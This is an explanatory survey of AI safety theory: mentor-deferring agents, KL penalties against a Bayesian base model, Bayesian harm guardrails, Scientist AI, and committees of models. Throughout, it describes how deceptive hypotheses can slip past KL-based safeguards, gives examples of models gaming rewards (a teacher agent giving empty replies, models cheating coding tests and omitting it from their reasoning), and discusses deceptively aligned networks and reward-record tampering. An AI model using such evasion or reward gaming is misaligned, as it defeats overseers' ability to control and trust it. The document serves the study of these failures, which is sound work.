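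The last reduction leaves the algorithm unchanged. The agent never sees payoffs, so its behaviour can't depend on them, and the guarantee from the second step holds for all payoff functions that satisfy local generalization. The payoff can therefore be the probability of moving into, or staying out of, any set of states. An agent that nearly matches the mentor on all such payoffs visits states with nearly the same probabilities as the mentor, so it earns nearly the same reward. The shortfall in total reward over $T$ rounds is at most $T+1$ times the regret from the second step. Since that regret goes to zero, the shortfall per round does too.

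The shortfall and the number of queries both grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. The table uses these rates, without constants or logarithms, to show how strongly the number of queries depends on the dimension.

| Dimension $n$ | Share of rounds with a query after a million rounds, 2024 | The same, 2025 | Rounds until the share is 1%, 2024 | The same, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | $10^{12}$ | $10^{8}$ |
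| 3 | 37% | 18% | $10^{28}$ | $10^{16}$ |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | $10^{84}$ | $10^{44}$ |

Ten numbers would describe most real situations very crudely, and even with so few, the agent would need help for longer than anyone could give it. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start, so that the mentor's answers don't have to cover the whole space. The agent also needs a perfect measure of distance, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar inputs perfectly, a major unsolved problem in machine learning.

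### What each agent takes for granted

| | Cohen and Hutter | Kosoy | Plaut and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's classes must contain | the true world and the mentor's policy | the true world and the advisor's policy, as one of $N$ pairs | the mentor's policy |
| The mentor | may follow any policy in the class, but must not cause the catastrophe | never enters a trap and sometimes acts optimally | follows one fixed rule, good or bad |
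| Lessons carry over to new situations through | world-models | hypotheses about the world and the advisor | distance between situations |
| Success means | matching the mentor in the long run, with no unprecedented events | nearly the best possible reward | nearly the mentor's reward |
| Requests for help | become rare, at no known rate | about $h^{1/4}$ | about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |

An agent that assumes more about the world can assume less about its mentor. Kosoy's agent can surpass a mediocre advisor because it has a complete list of possible worlds and can work out the best policy for each. Plaut and colleagues' agent knows nothing about the world in advance, so it has no basis for improving on the mentor.

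### Mentors who err

All three agents can learn a mentor's mistakes. Suppose the guard, when asked, once leaves the gate open with a shipment in the yard, and by luck nobody steals it. For the pessimistic agent, this event now has a precedent. The model that predicted zero reward after the event has lost all its weight, and the theorem no longer rules out the agent leaving the gate open on the next such night.

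Kosoy's agent is even more sensitive, because it checks only whether the advisor's probability of taking an action is zero. If the advisor enters a trap one time in a million, the true hypothesis no longer rules that action out. A deceptive hypothesis that describes the advisor correctly but predicts a large reward in the trap can then cause the agent to enter it.

If the mentor answers carelessly once, the agent of Plaut and colleagues can treat that answer as a similar case and take the same action in every nearby situation. Hedge's weights may still favour the right action, but the check meant to limit the harm from an error no longer does so. The 2025 proof also assumes that some policy in the class predicts every answer the mentor gives. No fixed rule can predict the answers of a guard who, in exactly the same situation, sometimes locks the gate and sometimes forgets.

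A mentor can also be consistently unsafe. Plaut and colleagues' guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance, so if the mentor has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each round, an agent that matches the mentor perfectly has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 10,000 rounds. Their 2024 paper says that a high-stakes application needs a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, it may be better not to build the application.

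Having the mentor watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong would not remove the problem. Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one too complicated for the mentor ever to stumble into alone. Their agent therefore relies on the mentor's actions rather than on the mentor's ability to judge the agent's.

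## A reward-seeking agent held close to a Bayesian imitator

An agent that defers to a mentor needs someone to answer its questions. Language model developers have commonly used a safeguard that needs no mentor. They train the model for reward but penalize it for moving away from a base model that only predicts what people write. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen and colleagues prove that this safeguard can fail if the base model is a Bayesian mixture. The agent can behave as one of the mixture's deceptive hypotheses predicts, and the penalty is small even if that hypothesis has very little weight.

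### What the penalty protects

The penalty is the KL divergence from the agent's policy $\pi$ to the base policy $\pi_0$, here in bits and over whole sequences of actions $x$. The agent's policy takes the place that the truth had in the bounds for mixtures, so the average runs over what the agent does. An agent that always produces a sequence to which the base gives a probability of 1/1,024 pays ten bits. Training maximizes the expected reward minus $\lambda$ times this cost. As Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a 2026 course on training language models, derives, the best policy for this objective is the base policy reweighted by the reward $r$:

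$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,2^{\,r(x)/\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 10$, ten extra units of reward double a sequence's relative probability. A sequence with zero probability under the base still has zero probability, however high its reward.

Suppose the base is the trusted person's own policy, under which some bad event has probability $b$. Merging all outcomes into "event" and "no event" can't raise the divergence, so an agent with a budget of $B$ bits causes the event with probability at most $(B+1)/\log_2(1/b)$. For $b = 2^{-1000}$ and a budget of 20 bits, this bound is 2.1%. The agent will never cause an event that the person would never cause. The protection is much weaker for events that are merely unlikely: 20 bits can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to about 70%, and a single bit can raise it to 4%.

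Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), identify a related weakness that doesn't depend on how the base was made. An agent can give a probability of 1% to an output with base probability $2^{-100}$ while its KL divergence from the base stays below one bit. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, so that huge overestimates are relatively common, some policies get arbitrarily high reward this way while being no more useful than the base. The reward models they tested appeared to have light-tailed errors, for which the KL penalty works.

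### Acting out a hypothesis

In practice the developer doesn't have the person's policy, only a predictor trained on what the person did. Training makes the divergence from the person to the predictor small, but keeping the agent close to the person requires a small divergence in the other direction, from the predictor to the person. Suppose the person never takes some action and the predictor gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence from the person to the predictor is 0.014 bits. An agent that copies the predictor exactly incurs no penalty, yet its divergence from the person is infinite.

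Suppose an agent now operates the warehouse gate at night. The owner has carelessly rewarded it for letting lorries through without a wait, so it earns one unit for every night the gate stays open. The true hypothesis $T$ is that the guard leaves the gate open with probability 1/1,024 each night. The deceptive hypothesis $D$ agrees with $T$ until the first snowfall and predicts an open gate every night after that. $D$'s program is 20 bits longer than $T$'s, so $D$ has about a millionth of $T$'s weight. It never snowed while the guard was at work, so the data have not changed that ratio.

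Now it snows, and the agent leaves the gate open night after night.

| Open nights in a row | Total cost in bits, base is the guard's policy | Total cost in bits, base is the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 30 | 20.0 |
| 30 | 300 | 20.0 |
| 365 | 3,650 | 20.0 |

The mixture's probability for $n$ open nights is about $2^{-10n}$ from $T$ plus $2^{-20}$ from $D$, and the second term doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. After two open nights, $T$ and $D$ have equal weight. After three, almost all the weight is on $D$, which predicts that this guard leaves gates open in winter, so the agent can keep leaving them open with almost no further divergence from the mixture.

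With $\lambda = 10$, the best agent held close to the guard's policy leaves the gate open on about 0.1% of nights, which is about as often as the guard does. The best agent held close to the mixture has a more than 99.99% chance of leaving it open every night of the year.

Without the reward, $D$ would have been nearly harmless, because an imitator that drew its actions from this mixture would follow $D$ about one time in a million. This fits Cohen and Hutter's view that imitation alone is probably safe. The bounds on a mixture's errors still hold, but they apply to data that the truth generates, and here the agent generates the actions. The base then treats these actions as evidence about the guard, just as a language model continues a transcript regardless of who wrote the earlier lines. If the base updated only on what the guard did, every open night would use about ten bits.

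### The theorem

The general result concerns Solomonoff's mixture $\xi$ over all programs. Let $U$ be the agent's utility function, $E$ an event that happens for the first time at time $t$, and $v$ any value below the best expected utility that the agent could reach according to the mixture. Then there is a policy $\pi$ with expected utility above $v$ and

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi) < K(U) + K(E) + K\bigl(v\,\xi(x_{<t})\bigr) + d \ \text{ bits}$$

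for all future actions together. $K$ is again the length of the shortest program. A utility function that adds up rewards has a very short one. The third term is the length of a number that tells a search for good policies when to stop, and since $v$ is free, one can pick it to make that number simple, perhaps at some cost in utility. The constant $d$ covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements.

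The proof adds a modified copy of every hypothesis to the mixture. Each copy behaves like its original until $E$ happens, then searches for a policy with value above $v$ and follows it. The modification takes $\Delta$ bits, where $\Delta$ is the sum on the right-hand side. Copies and originals make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so at that point the copies still have at least a share $2^{-\Delta}$ of the weight. Therefore $\xi(x) \ge 2^{-\Delta}\pi(x)$ for every continuation $x$, and the divergence can't exceed $\Delta$. The dominance property that limited the mixture's loss relative to the truth in prediction here limits the agent's penalty for no longer imitating the human.

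The bound has no term for the trusted person's behaviour or the amount of training data. As more data come in, some simple events happen for the first time, but others remain. The agent can imitate the person until one of the remaining events occurs and save its budget for that moment. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. The arrival of a particular date is such an event, and some very distant dates have short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

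Despite the theorem, a small enough budget could still rule this strategy out. Nobody can compute $\Delta$ for a real system, but if it were 500 bits, a total budget of 20 bits would be small enough. However, developers usually set the penalty per token (a word or fragment of a word), and an average divergence of 0.05 bits per token adds up to 500 bits over 10,000 tokens. The copies also run an unlimited search, which no program inside a real network could do.

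### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a language model. Their agent plays a teacher talking to a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight model without reward training, writes the student's lines and also serves as the teacher's base policy. A second model scores how positive each student reply sounds, from 0 to 1, and the teacher receives this score as its reward. An episode lasts 256 tokens.

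The usual fixed penalty per token didn't work well. Either the agent found a high-reward strategy and the penalty no longer mattered, or the penalty was so high that the agent never started to learn. The experiments therefore used a policy built so that it can't exceed a total budget per episode. Three agents were trained with a budget of 20 nats (28.9 bits) and four with 10 nats (14.4 bits), but one of the four was discarded because it had learned too little.

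With 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then gave empty replies too, which count as neutral and score 0.5. The teacher used most of its nats in the first few turns, after which the base model predicted more empty replies. It also switched from double to single spacing to fit more replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it couldn't leave every reply empty, but it used almost all of them to get closer to that.

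GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the base model's teacher to the 20-nat teacher in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat teacher in 84.7%. Doubling the episode length halved the divergence allowed per token but did not make the teacher more normal. Empty turns stayed about as frequent for the 10-nat teacher and became more frequent for the 20-nat teacher.

An agent with a KL budget of 10 nats can reliably do only things that the base model does at least about once in 22,000 tries. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent's behavior was further from that of real people than from the base model's imitation of them. Their doubt is a guess about the training data, though a reasonable one.

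As in the theorem, the agent in the experiment diverges from the imitator mainly when it switches to silence, and staying silent adds little further divergence. But the experiment doesn't reproduce the part of the theorem in which a policy is simple *because* it maximizes reward, since silence would be a simple policy under any reward. Unlike the policy in the theorem, the agent also didn't wait for an unprecedented event before switching.

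### Measuring the distance differently

Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event, is a worse choice than KL. A limit of 1% lets the agent carry out a disastrous plan with probability 1%, even if the base is the trusted person, who would never do it. Cohen and colleagues also prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the flawed reward.

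A cap on the ratio of probabilities is stricter than a KL budget. If the agent may not make any sequence more than 100 times as likely as the base does, it can follow $D$ for a year with a probability of at most 0.01%. That cap limits the KL divergence to 6.6 bits, but a KL budget of 6.6 bits alone would allow a probability of 38%. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests such a cap for heavy-tailed reward errors. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* cites a 2025 theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw for chi-squared divergence, which also penalizes large ratios more than KL does. If the flawed reward and the true one are sufficiently correlated, a limit on this divergence bounds the gap between them. However, the ratio cap restricts good ideas just as much, so a solution that the base finds once in a million tries can't rise above 0.01% either.

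### A cautious base

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose keeps the KL penalty and changes the base. They replace the mixture's average with the minimum over the top set, the rule from the imitation learner of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. As long as the true policy $\mu$ is in the set, this cautious base $\nu_\alpha$ gives no action more probability than the person does, and so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha) \ge \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$$

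Any agent within a given budget of the cautious base is therefore within the same budget of the real person. The paper summarizes the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

On the first snowy night, $T$ gives "leaves open" a probability of 1/1,024 and $D$ gives "locks" a probability of zero. The cautious base takes the lower value for each, so the agent can't lock the gate within any finite budget, and leaving it open would use ten bits. Its remaining option is to ask the guard, who locks the gate. $D$ then loses all its weight, and the base is $T$ from the next night on.

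As in the imitation learner, the weights must change only when the guard acts. If the agent's own actions counted as evidence and $\alpha$ were $2^{-30}$, five open nights would use 50 bits and push $T$ out of the top set, and later open nights would use none.

The agent needs human answers to stay this safe, and how many it needs depends on the weights, as it did for the imitator. The proposal is untested because nobody knows how to compute the cautious base for a large model. Cohen and colleagues mention using an ensemble of networks as the top set, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses.

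The method also limits what the agent can achieve. In an online discussion of the paper by Cohen and colleagues, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another answered that if past rewards tell us enough to judge a new situation, past behaviour probably tells us what is normal there. The first replied that reward extends further, because someone might gladly reward a cure for malaria even if the steps towards it were nothing a person would have tried. The objection seems right. A divergence measure penalizes unfamiliar plans whether they cure a disease or disable an alarm, and a mentor who doesn't know the next step can't supply it. The paper claims only "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

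A third participant compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that fool a classifier, and suggested checking that text looks normal both token by token and in summary. A penalty for diverging from the true human policy would do this automatically, but a learned judge of summaries would be another imitation with its own gaps.

### The penalty in later practice

The paper's premise that all leading language models are trained with this penalty was no longer true by 2026. Lambert reports that the training recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 omit it, and that developers now worry more about drift from the version of the model that generated the latest training data. One reason is that many rewards now come from automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests, which are harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

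They can be exploited. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that with a pass/fail reward, the best policy approaches the base model conditioned on passing as the penalty shrinks towards zero. Conditioning on passing preserves the relative probabilities of the different ways to pass. If the base model solves a hard problem honestly with probability $2^{-40}$ and passes the tests by cheating with probability $2^{-20}$, the ideal trained model cheats about a million times for every honest solution.

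Experiments have since tried the penalty on ordinary training tasks, which have no equivalent of the first snowfall, with mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute found that models learned to cheat on very hard coding problems with or without the penalty, but more often left the cheating out of their written reasoning when it was applied. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained models against AI judges and left the penalty out by default because they had not seen it improve performance. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a heavier penalty suppressed cheating, which otherwise reached 49.8%, but accuracy then stayed within three points of the untrained model's.

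Small penalties have worked better in other settings. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which studied agents that operate graphical interfaces, found that offline scores predicted real task success more reliably with a small penalty than without one. In *SpatialThinker* (2025), a small KL penalty led to better spatial reasoning than no penalty or a chi-squared penalty.

Two other papers keep the agent away from places where the reward is wrong, instead of keeping it close to human behaviour. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training towards solutions where small changes to the model barely affect the reward, because the reward tends to be more accurate there, and reports better results than with a KL penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to give low estimates where it might be wrong.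 The KL penalty considerably improved the policy trained with an ordinary reward model, but the policy trained with the pessimistic one did better without the penalty.

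## Harm estimates from a Bayesian posterior: the oracle guardrail and Scientist AI

A penalty for unfamiliar plans discourages a new cure as much as a new way to steal. A guardrail could instead assess each action only for whether it would do harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that blocks an action if harm is too probable under any sufficiently plausible hypothesis. Harm can be any yes-or-no event, and the owner doesn't need to write a rule for it if the data contain information about it. A later proposal, Scientist AI, replaces the exact posterior with a neural network that approximates it, which raises the question of how often training would produce a network that hides harm.

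### Which hypotheses the guardrail consults

Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of them correct. A vote can give the wrong answer because the correct member may be in the minority. But if all the theories are equally plausible, the highest harm estimate is at least as high as the correct member's. When some theories are more plausible than others, posterior weights can be used to decide which to consider.

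Suppose an agent wants to open the warehouse gate for an unscheduled lorry, and the owner tolerates a 10% risk of theft.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Probability of theft | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delivery | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| Careless driver | 0.09 | 5% | 0.0045 |
| Thieves in the lorry | 0.01 | 90% | 0.0090 |

The mixture's average is 1.4%, so a guardrail that used it would open the gate.

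The first proposition assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution, that no two hypotheses describe the same distribution, and that the true hypothesis has positive prior weight. The true hypothesis's posterior weight then tends to one, so from some point on it is the largest. The guardrail takes its harm estimate from the hypothesis with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability, which here is the thieves hypothesis, and blocks the action. Once the true hypothesis has the largest weight, this estimate is at least the true harm probability, because the chosen hypothesis has at least as large a product and no more weight.

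The proposition doesn't specify when that point is reached. If the thieves were real but their hypothesis still had a weight of only 0.001, the careless-driver hypothesis would have the highest product and the estimate would be 5%. Assuming independence also removes much of the problem of deception, because a hypothesis that has to apply the same distribution to every observation can't make accurate predictions at first and deceptive ones later.

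For data that depend on the past, the truth may never take the lead, since a deceptive hypothesis can match it indefinitely. But Ville's inequality still ensures that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the truth's posterior weight never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight $w$. Write $h_\nu$ for the harm probability under hypothesis $\nu$, and $h_T$ for the true one. With the same confidence, it follows that at every time

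$$h_T \le \max_\nu \frac{w_\nu(x_{<t})\,h_\nu}{\delta\,w}$$

With $w = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the table gives a limit of 18, which is useless for a probability. The stronger version takes the top set $S$ from the imitation learner of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. If its caution parameter $\alpha$ is below $\delta w$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the truth always belongs to $S$, and

$$h_T \le \max_{\nu \in S} h_\nu$$

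With $\alpha = 0.05$, the top set leaves out the thieves and the estimate is 5%. With $\alpha = 0.0004$, which is low enough for the guarantee, the set includes them and the estimate is 90%. As long as the truth is in the set, a deceptive hypothesis can cause the guardrail to block a harmless action, but not to approve one whose true risk exceeds the limit.

False alarms can persist, as with the dock that the agent never tried. Bengio and colleagues note that some simple hypotheses may call harmless actions harmful and still fit an arbitrarily large dataset. They suggest having a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour. The limit also applies to each action separately, so 25 actions that each carry an independent 10% risk would together have a 93% chance of causing harm.

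The top set also offers some protection against tampering, much as it did for the agent that could have seized the keyboard. The hypothesis that the data report all harm and the hypothesis that they report only recorded harm make the same predictions until the recording fails. After that, the data favour the second. If $\alpha$ is small enough, both hypotheses are very likely to be in the top set until the recording fails. If the first hypothesis counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the initial attempt to tamper.

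### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails on an agent that repeatedly chooses among ten actions. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and its average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a hypothesis, and all are equally likely at the start. An unusually high reward causes an explosion that ends the episode, so seeking reward can conflict with safety, as seeking profit can. Episodes last at most 25 steps.

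Across 10,000 episodes, the top-set guardrail's performance depended heavily on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was near zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When $\alpha$ was near one, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the mixture's average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, and sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward. The product rule was about as cautious as the top set with a small $\alpha$, although the data violated the rule's assumptions.

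A separate test without blocking measured how often the top set's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger $\alpha$, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, the estimate was usually too low when $\alpha$ was large. The good overall rate came from less dangerous actions, where underestimating the risk matters less. A 95% guarantee would need $\alpha$ below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which is at the overcautious end of the range. None of the 1,024 hypotheses was deceptive, since each used one reward rule throughout.

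With 1,024 hypotheses, a computer can check them all. For the real world, the paper leaves open how to estimate the posterior and how to search it quickly for cautious hypotheses. It also leaves open how to correct for a learned estimator's mistakes, since an agent might find loopholes in the estimator.

### From the mixture to its approximation

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) consider a learned estimator in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Several of them work at LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio co-leads. Their design is Scientist AI, which Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as a safer path than building ever more capable agents. Its core component is the Predictor, a neural network that estimates the probability of a statement given other statements.

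The earlier bounds limit the influence of deceptive hypotheses inside a correct mixture, but here the network that approximates the posterior could itself be deceptive. It could match the posterior on nearly every question and understate harm on the few that matter. Its errors would not shift weight to a rival, because there is only one network after training. Data from deployment can be used to train a later network, but it doesn't update the current one. The argument therefore has to show that training rarely produces such a network.

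### A posterior over statements in context

The training target is a Bayesian posterior over true-or-false statements. Before training, a preprocessing step labels almost all text as communication. For example, "the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth accelerates upward" is a fact about what someone wrote. Factual form is reserved for measurements, proofs, program outputs, and hypotheses whose truth is unknown. To explain why someone made a claim, the network must consider the possibility that the claim is true and assign it a probability. The owner can later ask about the world in factual form and get the probability that a statement is true, rather than what a person would say.

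Outside mathematics and science, few statements come with verified answers. The authors reply that the truth of a claim helps explain many people's statements at once, which gives the network a reason to learn it. They treat this as an assumption to test. They also concede that the network may have beliefs it can't express in language, so questioning it may not reveal everything it knows.

The target is a Bayesian mixture of causal models, with a prior that favours short descriptions and an assumption of realizability. A deceptive hypothesis can therefore be part of the target. The new guardrail relies on an estimate of the posterior average, whereas the oracle guardrail takes the highest harm estimate from a set of top hypotheses. If the true hypothesis assigns a theft a probability of 60%, and a deceptive hypothesis with a thousand times its weight assigns it zero, the average is 0.06%,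 and even a perfect approximation of the target would give that figure.

The paper's answer is that if a malicious agent dominated the posterior's explanations, people could find it by asking for those explanations. A posterior that modelled the agent correctly would also predict the harm the agent does, and the guardrail would react. This works for a hypothesis that *describes* a malicious agent, but it doesn't obviously work for the kind in Xu's essay, where simulated agents choose the hypothesis's answers and could say that no harm will follow.

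### Training that ignores consequences

Accuracy does not protect against self-fulfilling forecasts, as with the guard who does whatever the forecast says. Consequence-invariant training is meant to address this. The training process may use how well the network explains a fixed dataset, but it may not reward or select a network for what its answers would cause. Developers also may not choose between saved versions by their accuracy after deployment. Bengio said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that a system trained to be accurate in future could gain by making the world simpler to predict, for instance by killing everyone.

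The network still learns to predict what would follow from releasing an answer, treating the release as an intervention. If several election forecasts would each come true if published, for example, separate code chooses among them using criteria that people can inspect.

The formal definition uses shuffles, which rearrange possible futures but leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. Swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss is one. Write $p(Q \to Q')$ for the probability that one training step turns the network $Q$ into $Q'$. For every shuffle $\sigma$, the requirement is

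$$p(Q \to Q') = p(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q')$$

Training must treat a network and its shuffled version alike. The exact posterior is unchanged by every shuffle.

In the paper's example, a number moves one step right or left each round, and the chance of a step right equals the predictor's forecast if that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. A predictor could keep the number near 5 by forecasting that a step right is likely below 5 and unlikely above it, and every forecast would be accurate. A predictor that stays the same under shuffles can't do this, because any pull towards 5 must come with an equal pull towards −5. It could still keep the number near 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

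This protects only against steering between futures that the prior treats as interchangeable. A theft and a quiet night, for example, have different probabilities, so no shuffle simply exchanges them. The symmetry requirement also applies to the training process, and a partly trained network's errors can violate it.

### The theorem

For each answer, the guardrail compares the odds of harm if the answer is released with the odds if it is withheld. It withholds the answer if release would raise the log-odds of harm too much. The network supplies both estimates, so it could get a harmful answer released by understating the harm.

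The authors call a network dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would raise the total log-odds of a chosen harm above a set limit, compared with withholding every answer. The posterior is the judge of that rise, not the real world. They then sort all possible networks into loss bands, groups with nearly the same training loss. Two numbers enter the theorem. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band under random initialization. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can raise a band's share. At every step of training,

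$$\Pr(\text{the network is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

The proof starts with a single band, where the share of dangerous networks after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}}$ times the share at initialization, and so at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$. The average over the bands is therefore also at most $C_{\text{bad}}R_{\text{shell}}$. If one network in a billion is dangerous at each loss level and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, then at most one training run in a million produces a dangerous network. If training can multiply the share by a billion, the bound is 1, which is trivial for a probability.

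### Are dangerous networks rare?

The paper argues that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In its example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of the networks in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be $10^{-20{,}000}$.

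The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, and a deceptive network would be the clearest case where they aren't. One internal rule, such as "call it safe when the user is isolated", could produce all 10,000 errors. If one network in a million had that rule, the share of dangerous networks would be at least one in a million, however many users were added. How rare such rules are depends on how easily a network can represent them.

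An appendix replaces the independence calculation with a geometric one. For a given band, it bounds the dangerous share by

$$\exp\bigl(K_t + K_0 + \ln N - d\,\Psi\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is roughly the number of independent ways networks in the band can differ, and $\Psi$ measures how unusual a harmful pattern is. $N$ is the number of harmful patterns, and $K_0$ and $K_t$ measure how strongly initialization and training favour them. Suppose a network's errors point in a random direction in a million-dimensional space, and 10,000 of the dimensions matter for harm. Then about 1% of the squared error falls on the harmful dimensions, and the chance that 2% or more does is below $10^{-849}$.

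Errors in real networks don't point in random directions, and the paper acknowledges that the exponent can collapse if harmful errors lie along directions that barely affect the loss. It requires training to give harm questions a fixed share of the weight, but deception needs errors on only a few of these questions. If harm questions get 10% of the weight and those few are a millionth of them, a ten-bit error on each of the few raises the average loss by only a millionth of a bit, so the deceptive network would be in practically the same loss band as an honest one.

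Bengio gave the intuition behind the argument in the interview when he asked, "What evil can come from a randomly initialised neural net?" Such a network can do very little harm, but it has a high loss. A trained network is in a low-loss band, where every network is competent and where random initialization almost never lands. As the paper acknowledges, the argument requires dangerous networks to be rare at every loss level. The paper proposes searching narrow loss bands for them, which could refute a claimed value of $R_{\text{shell}}$ but not confirm one. Bengio called failure "astronomically unlikely", but the paper says nobody has formally established a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ for any specific scenario.

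### Does training avoid selecting them?

Consequence-invariance removes one reason $C_{\text{bad}}$ might be large, since training never rewards a network for the harm it could do. It doesn't rule out the deceptively aligned mesa-optimizer of Hubinger and colleagues, because training keeps such a network for its accuracy, which consequence-invariance allows. The remaining risk depends on whether gradient descent finds such networks more easily than honest ones with the same loss.

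The paper replies that the source of the errors is irrelevant. An inner optimizer would still need a coordinated pattern of errors, and training could favour that pattern only through an accidental link with something the optimizer responds to, such as the gradients. The paper suggests looking for this link by testing whether gradients or curvature differ between dangerous and harmless networks in the same band. This experiment would be useful, but the theorem requires only that $C_{\text{bad}}$ be finite.

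For readers who reject this premise, the paper shows that with enough computation the network approaches the posterior, so the system becomes safe if a guardrail based on the exact posterior is safe. Even this result needs an assumption, because small increases in risk from individually acceptable answers can compound. If each of 1,000 answers multiplies the odds of harm by $e^{0.01}$, an increase of about 1%, a risk of one in a million grows to about 2%.

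### What the safety case leaves out

The theorem covers harm that requires many coordinated errors or very large ones. It excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, though these can do just as much damage. The guard's gate lies mostly outside its scope, because one wrong answer on one night is enough to cause harm. The theorem also excludes deliberate misuse, hostile queries, data that someone has chosen to distort the posterior, agents built on top of the Predictor, and interactions between several Predictors.

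Safety is defined by the posterior's estimate of harm, so a hazard missing from that estimate doesn't count. If the data contain no sign that thieves use unscheduled lorries, a network that agrees with the posterior and opens the gate to one is safe by definition. The paper treats whether the posterior captures real hazards as a separate question, which its theorems don't settle.

Outside critics have mostly addressed the 2025 proposal. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system asked how to cure cancer might recommend building an agent to do it. The guardrail might catch this recommendation, but the theorem doesn't cover harm from such an agent. The essay also argues that learning causes requires acting. A commenter replied that causes usually precede their effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The essay's claim is overstated because a dataset can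 include other people's experiments, though a system that can't run its own may learn more slowly. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one component of a wider system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

The 2026 paper lists requirements for the preprocessing step but gives no finished algorithm for it. In the interview, recorded before the paper came out, Bengio described two planned experiments. One would train models with fewer than ten billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other would fine-tune a larger existing model and check whether deception declines as training continues. The second is cheaper, but the mathematical guarantee doesn't cover it because the guarantee requires training from scratch. His team has also had trouble checking that fine-tuning doesn't reduce ability.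 They found that most open-weight models score worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had trained them to do well on those tests. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

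## Committees of models and consensus sampling

Scientist AI relies on a single trained network, so if training goes wrong, there are no other models to compare it with. A developer could instead train several models and compare their answers, which is far easier than averaging over all programs. A committee that answers only when its members all agree never errs if one of them is always right, so part of the earlier guarantee carries over. But the developer has less reason to believe that such a member exists. A prior over all programs gives some weight to every computable truth, whereas five or ten trained models may all have the same fault.

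### Query by committee

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky's *Query by Committee* (1992) uses disagreement between models to reduce the number of labels a learner needs, rather than to prevent harm. The learner trains a committee on the labels it has, then requests the label of an input that splits the committee evenly. With a large committee, that label rules out about half of the remaining hypotheses and so provides about one bit of information. Late in training, the label of a randomly chosen input provides almost no information, because nearly all the remaining hypotheses agree on it.

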